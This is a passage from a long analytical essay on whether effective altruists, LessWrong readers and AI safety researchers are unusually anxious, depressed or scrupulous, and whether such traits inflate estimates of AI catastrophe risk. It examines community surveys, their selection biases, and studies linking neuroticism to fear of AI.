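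Random error in a short test makes differences between groups look smaller than they are. The observed d is roughly the true d multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of variation in scores that isn't random error. With a reliability of 0.7, a true difference of 0.45 would appear as 0.45 × √0.7 ≈ 0.38. So random error could have made a real difference look smaller in the 2018 survey, but it's very unlikely to have made a group of 1,500 anxious people look calm.

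A longer test would reveal more about gloom and irritability, but the two TIPI items are well chosen for finding out whether members are anxious, since they cover almost exactly that. Their weakness is that people have to judge how anxious they are compared with others, so someone whose friends are all very anxious about human extinction may consider themselves quite calm.

Recruitment is a problem in all three surveys because the respondents were volunteers. AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum. *Survey for EAs* (Cameron B, Judd R and Hodgeson, 2024), the invitation to effective altruists, described the survey as short and anonymous. One person started the alignment survey but found it long and gave up. They expected it to attract junior people with time to spare, and thought its connection to a little-known, for-profit company would put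 many others off.

AE Studio replied that the survey took about 15 minutes, that around 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work, and that around 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Some worked at well-known organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a good answer to the criticism that the respondents weren't really alignment researchers, but it doesn't show whether anxious researchers were more or less likely than calm ones to take the survey.

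Conscientiousness scores might partly reflect who volunteers, since people who finish long questionnaires are probably diligent. The EA Survey's optional section and AE Studio's survey both found some above-average conscientiousness. But the LessWrong readers who answered 44 questions on another website and came back to report their results averaged only the 35th percentile.

### What makes members unusual

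Members of these communities seem to differ from other people more in how they think than in how anxious they are. Openness was above the norm on LessWrong and in both of AE Studio's groups. Effective altruists in the 2018 survey rated themselves higher on openness than on any other trait, at 5.48 out of 7, but Rethink Priorities didn't report a difference from the norm. The norm came from people who volunteered for online studies of music, and they may also tend to be open to new experiences.

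AE Studio suspected that its respondents' high openness came mostly from an interest in ideas rather than in art and beauty, though it didn't measure the two separately. The 2018 survey measured interest in ideas more directly, using four statements about need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking hard. One statement was "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me". The 1,511 people who answered averaged 4.35, near the top of the scale. Rethink Priorities compared them with American and British participants who had answered a longer questionnaire containing the same four items, and effective altruists scored higher than both groups. Rethink Priorities thought the high proportion of men among the effective altruists explained part of the difference but probably not all of it, because the gap was relatively large.

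A contributor to the forum discussion *Personality traits associated with being involved in EA* called these scores extremely high and guessed that effective altruists would also do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers.

Need for cognition could draw people into AI safety without fear playing any part. Someone who enjoys abstract argument may read a long essay about superintelligence for pleasure, and keep reading until they are persuaded or find a flaw. This would still be selection by temperament, but the trait gives people no obvious reason to overestimate danger. The evidence for it is also better than the evidence for neuroticism, at least among effective altruists.

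LessWrong readers also scored high on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire about traits associated with autism, such as attention to detail and difficulty with social situations. The 367 people who reported a score in the 2012 survey averaged 24.1, compared with 16.4 for the test's control group, and about three-quarters of them scored above the control average.

The test's designers found that 80% of people with an autism diagnosis score 32 or more. Fewer than a quarter of the LessWrong scores can have been that high, since the top quarter began at 30. The survey's author also pointed out that a score above 32 doesn't tell you how likely someone is to be autistic. The result should be discounted somewhat too, because fewer than a third of respondents reported a score, and people who already suspect that they are autistic are presumably keener to take the test. Men and people in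 mathematical fields also tend to score higher than average, and LessWrong had many of both.

### Caution and optimism

AE Studio's survey doesn't show that alignment researchers or effective altruists are more cautious than other people. AE Studio presented it as a sign of caution that under 15% of respondents in each group had a strong taste for risk, defined as a score of 4 or more on a scale from 1 to 5. But it gave no figures for other people on the same questionnaire. If scores in an ordinary population followed a bell curve around 3, with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of people would score that high.

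The finding that leaders are extremely optimistic at least compares one group of alignment researchers with another. AE Studio asked people how well statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist" described them, so the answers concern temperament rather than AI. Only about 22 of the roughly 125 respondents (18%) were leaders, and some may have been running very small or informal projects. Optimists may be more likely to start organisations, or people who have to raise money and motivate staff may come to see themselves as optimists.

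Alignment researchers in the survey also said whether they expected significant progress on alignment before artificial general intelligence arrives, and predicted how their colleagues would answer. They were more hopeful than they predicted their colleagues would be, even though most didn't think current research was on track to solve the problem. Alignment researchers apparently overestimate how pessimistic their field is, and outsiders, who know fewer of them, could easily make the same mistake.

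## Are anxiety and depression more common in these communities, and which comes first?

Depression, autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) are probably more common among LessWrong readers than in the general population. The evidence on anxiety is weaker, because people were told in advance that the surveys with the highest figures were about mental health. No survey measured people before they joined, so nobody knows how much of their distress began earlier.

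### General surveys of readers

In 2016, 3,083 people took a survey of the LessWrong "diaspora", meaning readers of the site and of the blogs that grew up around it. The organisers counted clinical diagnoses and self-diagnoses separately, then compared the clinical ones with base rates from Wikipedia, using American figures where they could find them. They concluded that respondents were at significant extra risk of autism, ADHD and depression. They also asked about anxiety disorders, but didn't include them in that conclusion.

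That fits poorly with the idea that fear draws people in, because anxiety disorders should then have been among the first conditions to stand out. Readers' depression could still raise their scores on the usual trait-anxiety questionnaire.

The comparison with Wikipedia is rough because more than 80% of the respondents were men, and base rates normally cover both sexes. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so a mostly male group should have less of it than the base rate, which makes the excess more convincing. They diagnose autism and ADHD more often in men, so sex probably explains part of the excess in those conditions. The sample also wasn't close to the field of AI safety. About 64% of those asked regularly read Slate Star Codex, and only 13% regularly read LessWrong.

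Comparing effective altruists with other readers of the same blogs avoids the problem of base rates. Scott Alexander did this in *Effective Altruists* (2015), using LessWrong's 2014 survey. He had repeatedly heard at EA meetings that people with a lot of depression, anxiety and self-hatred join the movement to prove that they are good or to punish themselves, and he decided that this theory "seems totally false". But the comparison shows only that effective altruists had about as much mental illness as other LessWrong readers, and both groups could still have more than the public.

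Larger surveys of Slate Star Codex readers gave similar results. In 2017 the link between being an effective altruist and having a diagnosis was weak and not statistically significant. Effective altruists were, if anything, slightly less likely to have ever taken SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant. The 2019 survey, which 8,171 people took, did find a small difference. Among readers who answered the relevant questions, the results were:

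| | Effective altruists | "Sorta" effective altruists | Other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a formal diagnosis | 33.9% | 33.4% | 29.6% |
| Had a diagnosis or suspected a condition | 62.6% | 63.0% | 60.4% |

Formal diagnoses are about four percentage points more common among effective altruists than among other readers. When people who only suspect they have a condition are included, the gap falls to about two points, which could easily be due to chance. Among people who reported any condition, 54% of effective altruists had a formal diagnosis, compared with 49% of other readers. So effective altruists may be more likely to see a clinician, rather than more likely to be ill.

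Politics has a similar effect on diagnosis. According to *Welcome (?), Infowars Readers* (2020), liberal readers of Slate Star Codex were 60% more likely than conservative ones to have a formal diagnosis of depression, but only 30% more likely to have diagnosed themselves. Alexander suggests that people on the left may trust psychiatry more. Self-diagnosis may overcount disorders, because people who read a psychiatrist's blog probably know the symptoms of many disorders and may see them in themselves too readily.

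These totals also combine very different conditions. The 2017 analysis counted autism, schizophrenia and alcoholism alongside depression and anxiety, so even a large difference wouldn't have shown that effective altruists were anxious. Separate rates would be more useful. Astral Codex Ten's write-up of the 2025 survey didn't discuss depression or anxiety, but it linked to the overall results and to the individual answers of the 5,500 people who agreed to share them.

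### Surveys about mental health

A 2018 survey of 303 effective altruists found much higher rates. Among respondents, 45% had been formally diagnosed with at least one condition on its list, and 71% had either been diagnosed with one or suspected they had one. The organisers compared this with national rates of mental disorder, which were at most about 25% in the countries they looked at. They were certain there was some kind of selection, but couldn't tell whether people with disorders were more likely to join EA or more likely to take the survey.

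Part of the gap may arise because national figures like these usually estimate how many people have a disorder in a given year, whereas someone who recovered from depression ten years ago can still report a formal diagnosis.

The rest could come entirely from who answered. Suppose a share p of the community has a diagnosis, and these people are r times as likely as everyone else to take the survey. The share of respondents with a diagnosis will then be

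pr / (pr + 1 − p).

If 25% of people have a diagnosis and they are 2.5 times as likely as the others to take the survey, the survey will find a rate of about 45% (0.625 / 1.375). For example, this would happen if 10% of people with a diagnosis took the survey and 4% of the others did. If the true rate is instead the 34% that effective altruists reported in the 2019 reader survey, people with a diagnosis only have to be 1.6 times as likely to respond to produce the same result.

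It's easy to believe that r was well above 1. The survey asked whether EA should spend money on mental health resources for its members. Of the people who thought they could benefit from such resources, 72% agreed that this would be an effective use of the community's resources, compared with 43% of everyone else. People with a mental health condition were much more likely to expect to benefit, so they had more reason to care about the subject and spend time on the questionnaire.

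The respondents' gender mix also suggests that the sample was unusual. About 12% said they were neither male nor female or declined to answer, compared with about 4% in that year's general EA Survey. The organisers suspected that this group might have higher rates of mental illness.

The next mental health survey, in 2021, was openly aimed at people who were struggling, and the organisers discarded four early responses from people who said they weren't. Of the 322 people who said what they could use support with, 66% chose anxiety, 60% depression and 49% burnout. These figures are useful for planning a therapy programme, which was the survey's purpose, but they don't measure how common anxiety is in EA, since people without problems weren't supposed to answer.

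A third survey, in 2023, was open to anyone who wanted to improve or maintain their mental health or productivity, and nearly 190 people took it. Their average life satisfaction was 6.6 out of 10, which was below the 2018 EU average of 7.3 and close to the averages for Greece and Hungary. The EU average is a poor benchmark because it covers all ages, while the respondents were 29 years old on average, lived mostly in the United States and Britain, and answered after a pandemic and the collapse of FTX. The organisers had advertised heavily in EA groups interested in mental health, and warned that the results couldn't show how common any problem was in the community. Even in this sample, 58% rated their mental health as good or better.

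In February 2026, Rethink Wellbeing, which runs therapy-based courses for effective altruists and worked on the 2023 survey, launched the *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026* (2026). Its form invites people "whether you're thriving, struggling, or somewhere in between". This wording may persuade a few more healthy people to take part, but people still know the topic before they start. The organisers of the 2018 survey suggested putting mental health questions in the annual EA Survey, which would be better because people who don't care about the topic would answer them too.

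### The survey behind the recent figures

Recent discussions of mental health in AI safety mostly quote a survey that Spencer Greenberg described to 80,000 Hours. In it, 68% of respondents had trouble switching off from work, 60% had imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job), 59% had some experience of burnout and 56% felt guilt. Fewer reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%). The median respondent ticked six challenges from a list, and 52% said such problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness.

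These figures cover a much broader group than AI safety workers, though forum posts have presented them as figures about AI safety. Clearer Thinking invited people who were working, or had worked, on existential risk, climate change, animal welfare, global health and other large problems, and told them the survey was about psychological challenges. One forum writer assumed, without checking, that the AI safety workers who responded were doing about the same as the other respondents, or worse.

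The sample was also small, at about 80 respondents, so the 29% figure for hopelessness or depression has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, not counting any bias from who chose to answer.

Including former workers was a good decision, since most surveys of the field miss people who leave because of distress. But someone who left three years ago may remember the job as worse than it was, and combining past and present workers makes it harder to tell how either group is doing now.

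### Compared with young academics

Effective altruists and safety researchers are mostly young and well educated, so PhD students and postdocs are a fairer comparison than the whole population. A commenter on the EA Forum used a language model to find figures for them, and set them beside Clearer Thinking's results:

| Problem | People in high-impact work | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Work and rest | 68% had difficulty switching off | 49% of PhD students in an international survey described a long-hours culture at their university |
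| Imposter feelings | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students had them frequently |
| Depression | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms, according to a meta-analysis |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry around their work | 17% had clinically significant symptoms, according to the same meta-analysis |
| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin were severely lonely during the pandemic |
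| Leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdocs in an international survey had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

The anxiety figures, which look furthest apart, measure different things. People can tick "anxiety or worry" on a list with much milder anxiety than it takes to reach the clinical threshold on a symptom questionnaire. Plenty of PhD students worry about their work without having clinically significant anxiety.

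Greenberg's remark that very few respondents seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression is closer to what the meta-analysis measured. By one estimate, about half of the PhD students with clinically significant symptoms would be diagnosed if they all saw a clinician. That would be about 12% of all PhD students for depression and 8.5% for anxiety. Greenberg gave no percentage, so it's hard to say whether "very few" is less than that. But a survey advertised as being about psychological challenges should have found a lot of clinical anxiety if it were common in the field.

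Another commenter objected that academia is notorious for poor mental health, so doing no worse than postdocs is hardly reassuring. That's right if the question is whether these communities need help. But the way to find out whether they attract unusually anxious people is to compare their members with otherwise similar people, even if those people also have poor mental health.

Safety researchers may have worse mental health than the mix of people in this survey. Another forum commenter guessed, without much confidence, that people working on existential risk have worse mental health than graduate students. The available surveys can't show whether this is true. A better survey would resemble one of economics PhD students, in which researchers emailed all 1,138 students in eight leading American departments and 513 (45%) responded. Those researchers knew how many people hadn't responded,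 which someone who posts a survey link on a forum can't know.

### Does the fear cause the distress?

The most direct evidence that AI risk makes people anxious comes from therapists. In Ivanov's *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist who helps people in the field describes problems that seem highly specific to them and go beyond "doomerism". Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, also spoke to therapists whose patients mostly work on existential risk. They said that people often feel a kind of high when they discover an important problem that few others take seriously, then slide into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, compulsively checking the news and feeling unable to stop working. Rodriguez had felt the high herself.

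A person who was excited at first and became hypervigilant later fits the strain explanation well. But therapists see only people who seek therapy. They may also meet these patients after the distress has begun, and have to rely on the patients' memories of what came before.

Comparisons within one person's life help somewhat. One forum commenter wrote that trying to help with AI safety had upset them in a way that work on poverty and animal welfare hadn't. Since their temperament was the same in each case, something about AI safety presumably made the difference. It might have been the size of the danger, but the commenter also described how little support or understanding people outside the main hubs get from those around them.

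Ordinary working conditions could also explain much of the distress. The commenter who made the comparison with academics argued that people in AI safety have a flattering reason to blame their distress on the importance of their work, when long hours, weak boundaries and competition for status might be enough to cause it. Someone replied that AI safety is relatively well funded and lacks academia's insecurity. The first commenter responded that much of the field depends on short programmes. Organisers in the field expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, while a 2025 estimate counted about 1,100 full-time jobs at organisations devoted to AI safety. That estimate was probably too low, and fellowships are often short or part-time, but temporary work is clearly common. Having to reapply for work every few months may well make people anxious, even if they never think about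 extinction.

The 2018 survey found no sign that the most involved members of EA had the worst mental health, though we would expect them to if EA caused a lot of distress. Its organisers ran 20 regressions relating four measures of mental illness to people's involvement in EA, their attendance at meetings, the effect of EA ideas on their lives, their donations, and a total of all four. In 17 of them, more involvement went with slightly better mental health, though none of the results was statistically significant. For instance, about 52% of people who didn't attend EA meetings had a diagnosis, compared with 44% of those who attended often.

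The agreement between the 17 results is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all come from the same 303 people and the measures overlap. The survey was also too small to rule out a modest harmful effect. If people withdraw when they become depressed, the most involved members will look healthy even if the movement makes people ill.

The general EA Survey of 2022 had a larger and more representative sample, and asked people directly how EA had affected their mental health. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, by the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, reports that most said the effect was neutral or good. A quick analysis by Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between more and less engaged members, or between people focused on near-term causes and those focused on longtermist ones, which aim to protect the distant future and include preventing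 an AI catastrophe.

This survey is the best evidence against the idea that fear of extinction makes effective altruists ill, but it has three weaknesses. People who left because EA was bad for them mostly didn't answer. Those who stayed had to guess what their mental health would have been like without EA, and a person inclined to worry about the world might have spent those years dreading climate change instead. The survey is also four years old, and expectations about AI have changed a great deal since. The community health team notes that the results may be different now because concern about existential risk has risen.

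Working on AI safety may even ease the fear. According to a summary of the interview by Rodriguez, some of Clearer Thinking's respondents said they became less anxious once they started doing something concrete about the problem. If this is common, the work offsets some of the distress that believing in the danger causes, and a survey of employed researchers will underestimate that distress. The most frightened people might be those who accept the arguments but have no way to act on them.

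### Measuring people before they join

Suppose 30% of members in each of two communities have an anxiety disorder. In the first, all of them had it before they joined. In the second, 15% of members had it before joining, the same rate as among their friends who didn't join, and another 15% developed it afterwards. A survey of current members would give the same result for both. A correlation between anxiety and years of involvement wouldn't reliably distinguish the two communities either, because anxious people may leave sooner, and people who joined in 2015 may have differed from those who joined in 2025.

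The 2018 survey asked which conditions people had but not when they started, so its results can't distinguish a lifelong anxiety disorder from one that appeared a year after somebody read about AI risk. Asking when symptoms began would be an easy improvement. Memories of onset are unreliable, but a job someone took at 25 clearly didn't cause a disorder diagnosed at 15.

A proper study would follow people from before they encountered the arguments. Researchers could give first-year university students an anxiety questionnaire, see who later joined an AI safety or EA group, and test everyone again each year. If future members were already more anxious at the start than classmates of the same age, sex and subject, that would suggest that anxious people are drawn to these groups, and if the gap later widened, that would suggest that involvement was a strain. Both could happen, and the study would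 show how much each contributed.

Fellowship applicants would be easier to find, and comparing those accepted with those rejected could help separate the effect of belief from that of work. They have already heard the arguments, so they can't show what first hearing them does. MATS, a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, has recently accepted between 4% and 7% of applicants, so many of those it rejects must closely resemble those it accepts. If both groups became more anxious over the next two years, the work couldn't be the main cause. However, rejection is itself upsetting, and many rejected applicants will find other work in the field. Researchers outside the programme would have to collect the answers, because applicants have a reason to seem calm to whoever is selecting them.

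By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the 5% significance level), the study would need about 16 / d² people in each group, where d is the difference in standard deviations. That is about 100 people per group for a difference of 0.4 and about 400 for a difference of 0.2. There are more than 2,000 research fellowships a year, so several programmes together could recruit even 400 per group.

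Researchers would have to keep following people after they left. If the work causes the distress, leaving should bring some relief, but it may come slowly or not at all. One anonymous survey respondent described spending years unhappy in a career chosen for its impact, then trying to return to their old job working with children and finding they could no longer do it as well. By then their confidence and finances had suffered too, so they would have reported distress on a questionnaire long after they left the work that had harmed them.

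## Are members unusually scrupulous?

In Clearer Thinking's survey of people in high-impact work, slightly more respondents reported guilt than anxiety or worry, so perhaps these communities attract scrupulous people rather than anxious ones. Nobody has tested this directly, because no community survey seems to have used a scrupulosity questionnaire. On the closest measures, from the 2018 EA Survey, effective altruists look fairly ordinary.

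### From sin to factory farms

Scrupulosity was considered a religious problem before psychiatrists took it up. Huppert and Fradkin (2016), in *Validation of the Penn Inventory of Scrupulosity (PIOS)*, describe it as religious obsessive-compulsive symptoms, and as a common form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have recurring distressing thoughts (obsessions) and repeat certain acts to relieve the distress (compulsions). The relief doesn't last, so the cycle starts again. PsyToolkit, a website that hosts psychological tests, lists fear of going to hell as a typical religious obsession, and excessive prayer and asking clergy for reassurance as typical compulsions.

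Secular scrupulosity works the same way. Simply Psychology's *Religiosity, Spirituality, and OCD-Related Symptoms in Clinical & Nonclinical Samples* defines scrupulosity as pathological guilt or a pathological sense of responsibility about moral or religious matters, a definition that includes atheists. In *Scrupulosity*, a short talk at a 2019 EA conference in Boston, an effective altruist gave the example of someone plagued by thoughts of animals dying in factory farms, who keeps looking for ways to make an already vegan diet completely free of cruelty.

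Many vegans check ingredients without having a disorder. The speaker would call such checking a disorder only if it caused distress and interfered with the person's life. Experts disagree about whether scrupulosity is a kind of OCD, part of a personality disorder marked by perfectionism and rigidity, or a separate condition.

Rationalists and effective altruists often use "scrupulosity" more loosely, for a personality trait that everyone has to some degree. The blog post *Effective Altruism* (2020), by an outsider, offers "low scrupulosity" as an answer for effective altruists who ask why the writer keeps a distance. A member who claims to be scrupulous may therefore have a serious disorder or may just worry more than most people about doing wrong.

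### The Penn Inventory

The usual questionnaire for scrupulosity is the Penn Inventory of Scrupulosity, introduced in *Religious obsessions and compulsions in a non-clinical sample* (2002). Its 19 items measure fear of having sinned and fear of punishment from God, and highly devout students scored higher on both. Other researchers later tested it on 352 students and proposed cutting it to 15 items.

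In *The Penn Inventory of Scrupulosity (PIOS)-Revised* (2025), people rate how often they have each experience, from 0 (never) to 4 (constantly). Some items are religious, such as "I worry about heaven and hell". Others could apply to anybody, such as "I fear I will act immorally" and "I worry that I might have dishonest thoughts".

This mixture of religious and nonreligious items would understate scrupulosity in a mostly nonreligious community. Three of the first eight items mention sin, God, or heaven and hell. A believer who answers "often" to all eight scores 24 out of 32. An atheist with an equally troubled conscience would answer "often" to five and "never" to the other three, and score 15.

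The available norms don't help much either. PsyToolkit gives an average score of 18.98 out of 72 for 197 American psychology students, which corresponds to an average answer of about "almost never". But only 12.7% of the students were atheists or agnostics. A useful survey of AI safety researchers would have to score the secular items separately and give the same items to nonreligious people of similar age and education.

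### An obligation with no limit

A movement that asks how to do the most good might appeal to scrupulous people. The speaker in Boston remembered giving up meat as a young child and finding that the guilt disappeared, which suggested that the right rules could prevent any distress. Effective altruism (EA) offers rules backed by research. One commenter on the talk cared about EA partly because it soothed a need for certainty. Another, from a strongly religious background, recognised the feeling of having to be morally perfect.

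The speaker believed that EA "selects for scrupulous people (like me)" and then concentrates them in a tightly connected community. The childhood memory dates at least one member's scrupulosity to well before they joined, but it's one memory, from someone who chose to give a talk on the subject.

Membership can also make scrupulosity worse. An EA Forum commenter who accepts nearly all of the movement's philosophy called it an aggressive set of ideas and worried about pushing it on scrupulous people. The philosophy sets no upper limit on what morality demands, treats failing to help as equivalent to doing harm, and involves astronomical stakes. The speaker in Boston said EA had made them feel responsible for things they would never have thought of on their own, including the entire future.

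Someone who has promised a tenth of their income to charity knows when they have paid it. Preventing human extinction has no similar point at which a person has done enough, so a scrupulous person may find AI safety harder to cope with than giving to charity.

The speaker also thought EA had helped, because setting priorities means accepting that some good things won't get done. The speaker had seen more respect for self-care in EA than in other moral communities. So EA could plausibly attract scrupulous people and calm some of them.

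Members have also written a lot of advice on the problem. The best known is probably *Replacing Guilt*, a blog series by Nate Soares, who has led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Soares wrote it for people who use guilt to make themselves work, and argued that they would do better with other motives. Its popularity shows that some members recognise the problem, but it doesn't show how many do. In the 2016 LessWrong survey, 53% of those who answered had never heard of Soares's blog, and under 9% read it regularly.

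People can feel responsible for the world without being scrupulous. *Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022) describes the discovery, during the Covid pandemic, that there are no "adults in the room", meaning no serious people ready to take charge of a global crisis. A person could conclude from this that they ought to help, and not feel anxious about it.

### Ordinary scores on related traits

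The 2018 EA Survey measured maximising tendency, the desire to get the best rather than settle for good enough, with statements such as "No matter what I do, I have the highest standards for myself". It also measured how long people search through alternatives before choosing, and three aspects of empathy. The most relevant of these is personal distress, which is how upset and overwhelmed people get in tense situations or when others are suffering.

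| Trait | Effective altruists, 2018 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising tendency | 3.47 | 3.52 among 335 American adults |
| Searching through alternatives | 3.26 | 3.18 among 828 Ohio State University students |
| Personal distress | 2.53 | Similar in American undergraduates |
| Empathic concern (feeling for people in trouble) | 3.54 | Higher in American undergraduates |

The gap in maximising is tiny, about 0.07 standard deviations, and could easily be chance, which is surprising for a movement devoted to doing the most good. The gap in searching is also tiny, about 0.09 standard deviations. Men tend to score lower on these empathy scales, so the high proportion of men among effective altruists may explain their lower empathic concern and could also have hidden some excess personal distress.

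However, none of these traits is scrupulosity. The search items cover habits such as reading the whole menu in a restaurant, and someone who agonises over their moral duties can still order quickly. The maximising items are closer to scrupulosity, but a person with very high standards may enjoy meeting them. These results are evidence against the idea that effective altruists are perfectionists about everything, but much weaker evidence about guilt.

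The survey also allows a rough comparison between causes. Effective altruists who gave more priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, scored slightly lower on empathic concern. Rethink Priorities reported no significant link between prioritising these causes and either maximising or personal distress after accounting for age and sex. If troubled consciences drew people to AI risk in particular, at least one of those links should probably have appeared.

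### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

In the 2014 LessWrong survey, about 2.0% of respondents had a formal diagnosis of OCD and another 5.1% had diagnosed themselves, while 18.2% had a formal diagnosis of depression. The 2016 survey also covered OCD, but its organisers didn't count it among the conditions that stood out.

Slightly over 2% of people have OCD at some point in their lives, so the rate of formal diagnosis among LessWrong readers looks normal. But the 2% figure is meant to include people who have never seen a clinician. The International OCD Foundation's *America's OCD Care Crisis* (2025) reports that only a tiny fraction of people with the disorder ever get an accurate diagnosis and effective treatment. Even if half of the LessWrong readers who have OCD had been diagnosed, the true rate among readers would be 4%, about twice the normal one. However, well-educated readers of blogs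 about psychology may be unusually likely to seek a diagnosis.

OCD is a poor proxy for scrupulosity. Many people with OCD have obsessions about germs or locked doors instead of morality, and many scrupulous people don't have OCD.

Two newer surveys don't show how common OCD or guilt is among effective altruists, because neither sample was representative. In the 2021 survey for effective altruists who were struggling, 29 of 322 people (9%) said they could use support with OCD. Guilt wasn't a listed option, but at least one person wrote it in, and the organisers planned to add it in future. In the *2023 EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey Results*, the most common struggles were with concentration (55%), productivity (36%) and procrastination (34%).

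### Duty doesn't require a high estimate

Suppose two people both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%. One thinks this is terrible but stays in their job, while the other can't stop thinking that they might have helped, and retrains as a safety researcher. In this case, scrupulosity affects who works on the problem without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

Selection of this kind could even lower the average estimate in the field. Suppose estimates are evenly spread between 0 and 40%, among scrupulous people and others alike. Scrupulous people feel obliged to change careers for any risk above 10%, while others do so only for a risk above 20%. Three-quarters of the scrupulous people then join, compared with half of the others. The scrupulous members' estimates average 25%, and the other members' average 30%.

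This example is artificial, but it shows how surveying only members could mislead researchers. In a survey of these members, the scrupulous ones would give lower estimates, even though scrupulosity had no effect on what anyone believed. If scrupulosity did raise estimates, the same process could hide that effect. To avoid this, researchers would also have to survey people who know the arguments but didn't join.

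Respondents to the 2016 LessWrong survey were asked about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. This is close to a scrupulous person's worst fear, because people are punished for not having done enough. Only 5.1% of those who answered thought the argument was correct, and another 23.1% accepted it but thought its conclusions didn't apply, but 20.6% had felt some anxiety about it. People with OCD or an anxiety disorder were much more likely to have felt this anxiety. Of the roughly 800 people who had worried at all, about 88% had never done so for more than an hour.

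People who had worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to have donated to MIRI. Guilt or fear may have moved some of them to give, but the organisers suspected instead that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to worry about the basilisk.

### How guilt could raise an estimate

There is still a reasonable case that scrupulosity inflates risk estimates, because scrupulous people have a reason to err on the high side. A researcher who tells people the risk is 1% may feel partly responsible if a catastrophe follows, but one who says 30% has much less to feel guilty about if nothing happens.

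Suppose a researcher thinks the true risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20%. If overestimating and underestimating would feel equally bad, the natural estimate is 10%. If each point of underestimation would feel three times as bad as a point of overestimation, the estimate that minimises expected regret is 15%, because it is three times as likely to be too high as too low. The researcher's stated estimate would then rise from 10% to 15% without any new information about AI.

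Guilt could also affect what people are willing to think. The speaker in Boston described thought-action fusion, in which thinking something feels as serious as doing it. Someone who feels this way might find the thought "this will probably be fine" negligent and so avoid following it through. Psychologists also describe a second form, in which thinking about a disaster makes it seem more likely to happen. That would directly raise people's estimates of risk, especially if they think about disaster all day.

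Scrupulous people may also go looking for alarming material. Another commenter on the talk described people who feel they must find every relevant consideration, for fear of accidentally doing something inexcusable, and who end up seeking out the ideas most likely to make them feel guilty. But a thorough search should also turn up the best counterarguments.

Scrupulosity may also affect estimates of AI risk in ways that have no obvious direction. The speaker's compulsion was self-doubt, which they had learned partly from the norms of science and rationalism, where admitting ignorance is always safe. The speaker also thought that people who doubt their moral judgement tend to conform to an ideology. If such people also defer to their community about AI, their estimates will be high among alarmed colleagues and low among skeptical ones. Exaggeration is also a moral failing, so a person who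 worries about having dishonest thoughts might be especially careful not to overstate a risk, particularly if other people are choosing careers because of it.

No study seems to have tested any of this on estimates of AI risk. Researchers could ask people who know the arguments for their private forecast and for the number they would feel comfortable telling the public. If fear of blame matters, the gap should be larger for scrupulous people. If their private forecasts were also higher than other people's, guilt might be affecting what they believe as well as what they say.

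## Do more anxious people give higher estimates of AI risk?

More neurotic people tend to be slightly more afraid of AI. But nobody seems to have tested, even in 2025 or 2026, whether people with higher neuroticism or trait anxiety also give a higher probability of an AI catastrophe. The closest evidence from inside these communities is about which causes effective altruists favour, and neuroticism made no clear difference to their preferences.

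### Fear of AI in the general public

In 2022, Sindermann and colleagues published surveys of 367 people in Germany and 879 in China, who answered a Big Five questionnaire and a few questions about accepting and fearing AI. In both countries, people higher in neuroticism were more afraid of AI, and the correlations were similar. When the researchers considered several characteristics together, the link with neuroticism was small but statistically significant in Germany. In China it just missed significance, and less agreeable people were more afraid. The researchers described most of the effects as small and thought factors other than personality must also matter.

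A follow-up study examined which part of neuroticism accounted for the link with fear of AI. It separately measured proneness to fear, sadness and anger in 351 English-speaking adults recruited through a personality-testing website. All three were correlated with fear of AI, but proneness to sadness had the strongest link. On its own, it explained 3.7% of the variation in fear of AI, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19.

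Random error in the questionnaires probably made this correlation look weaker than it is. The fear scale had three questions, and people's answers to them were only modestly consistent (a reliability of 0.62). The sadness scale had a reliability of 0.83. Correcting for both gives a correlation of 0.192 / √(0.62 × 0.83) ≈ 0.27, which still accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

Sadness predicted fear of AI better than fearfulness did. Earlier research reviewed in *Attitudes towards AI* found that attachment anxiety, roughly a fear of being abandoned by people one is close to, predicts negative attitudes to AI. An American survey found the same for loneliness. So the people who dislike AI may be unhappy or lonely rather than quick to notice danger. That would fit badly with the idea that AI safety attracts people because they are alert to threats.

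Not every study finds a link with neuroticism. In a Turkish sample, agreeableness predicted negative attitudes to AI and neuroticism didn't. A second German study also found a link only with agreeableness. Neuroticism probably does have a weak link with fear of AI, with a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.3, which a small study can easily miss.

### Fear and probability

None of these studies measured how likely people think a catastrophe is. On the follow-up study's fear scale, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with three statements: that they fear AI, that AI will destroy humankind, and that it will cause job losses. Someone who fears only for their job could therefore score fairly high.

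Of the three statements, the one about destroying humankind is the closest to an estimate, and it had the strongest link with sadness. This is the best evidence from the public that temperament affects beliefs about extinction as well as feelings about AI. But people who agree with the statement may have very different estimates in mind. One may think the chance is 20% and worth taking seriously, while another may think it is 90%.

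By comparison, AI researchers in 2023 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard University, reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A researcher who answered 5% might be much more frightened by the risk than one who answered 50%.

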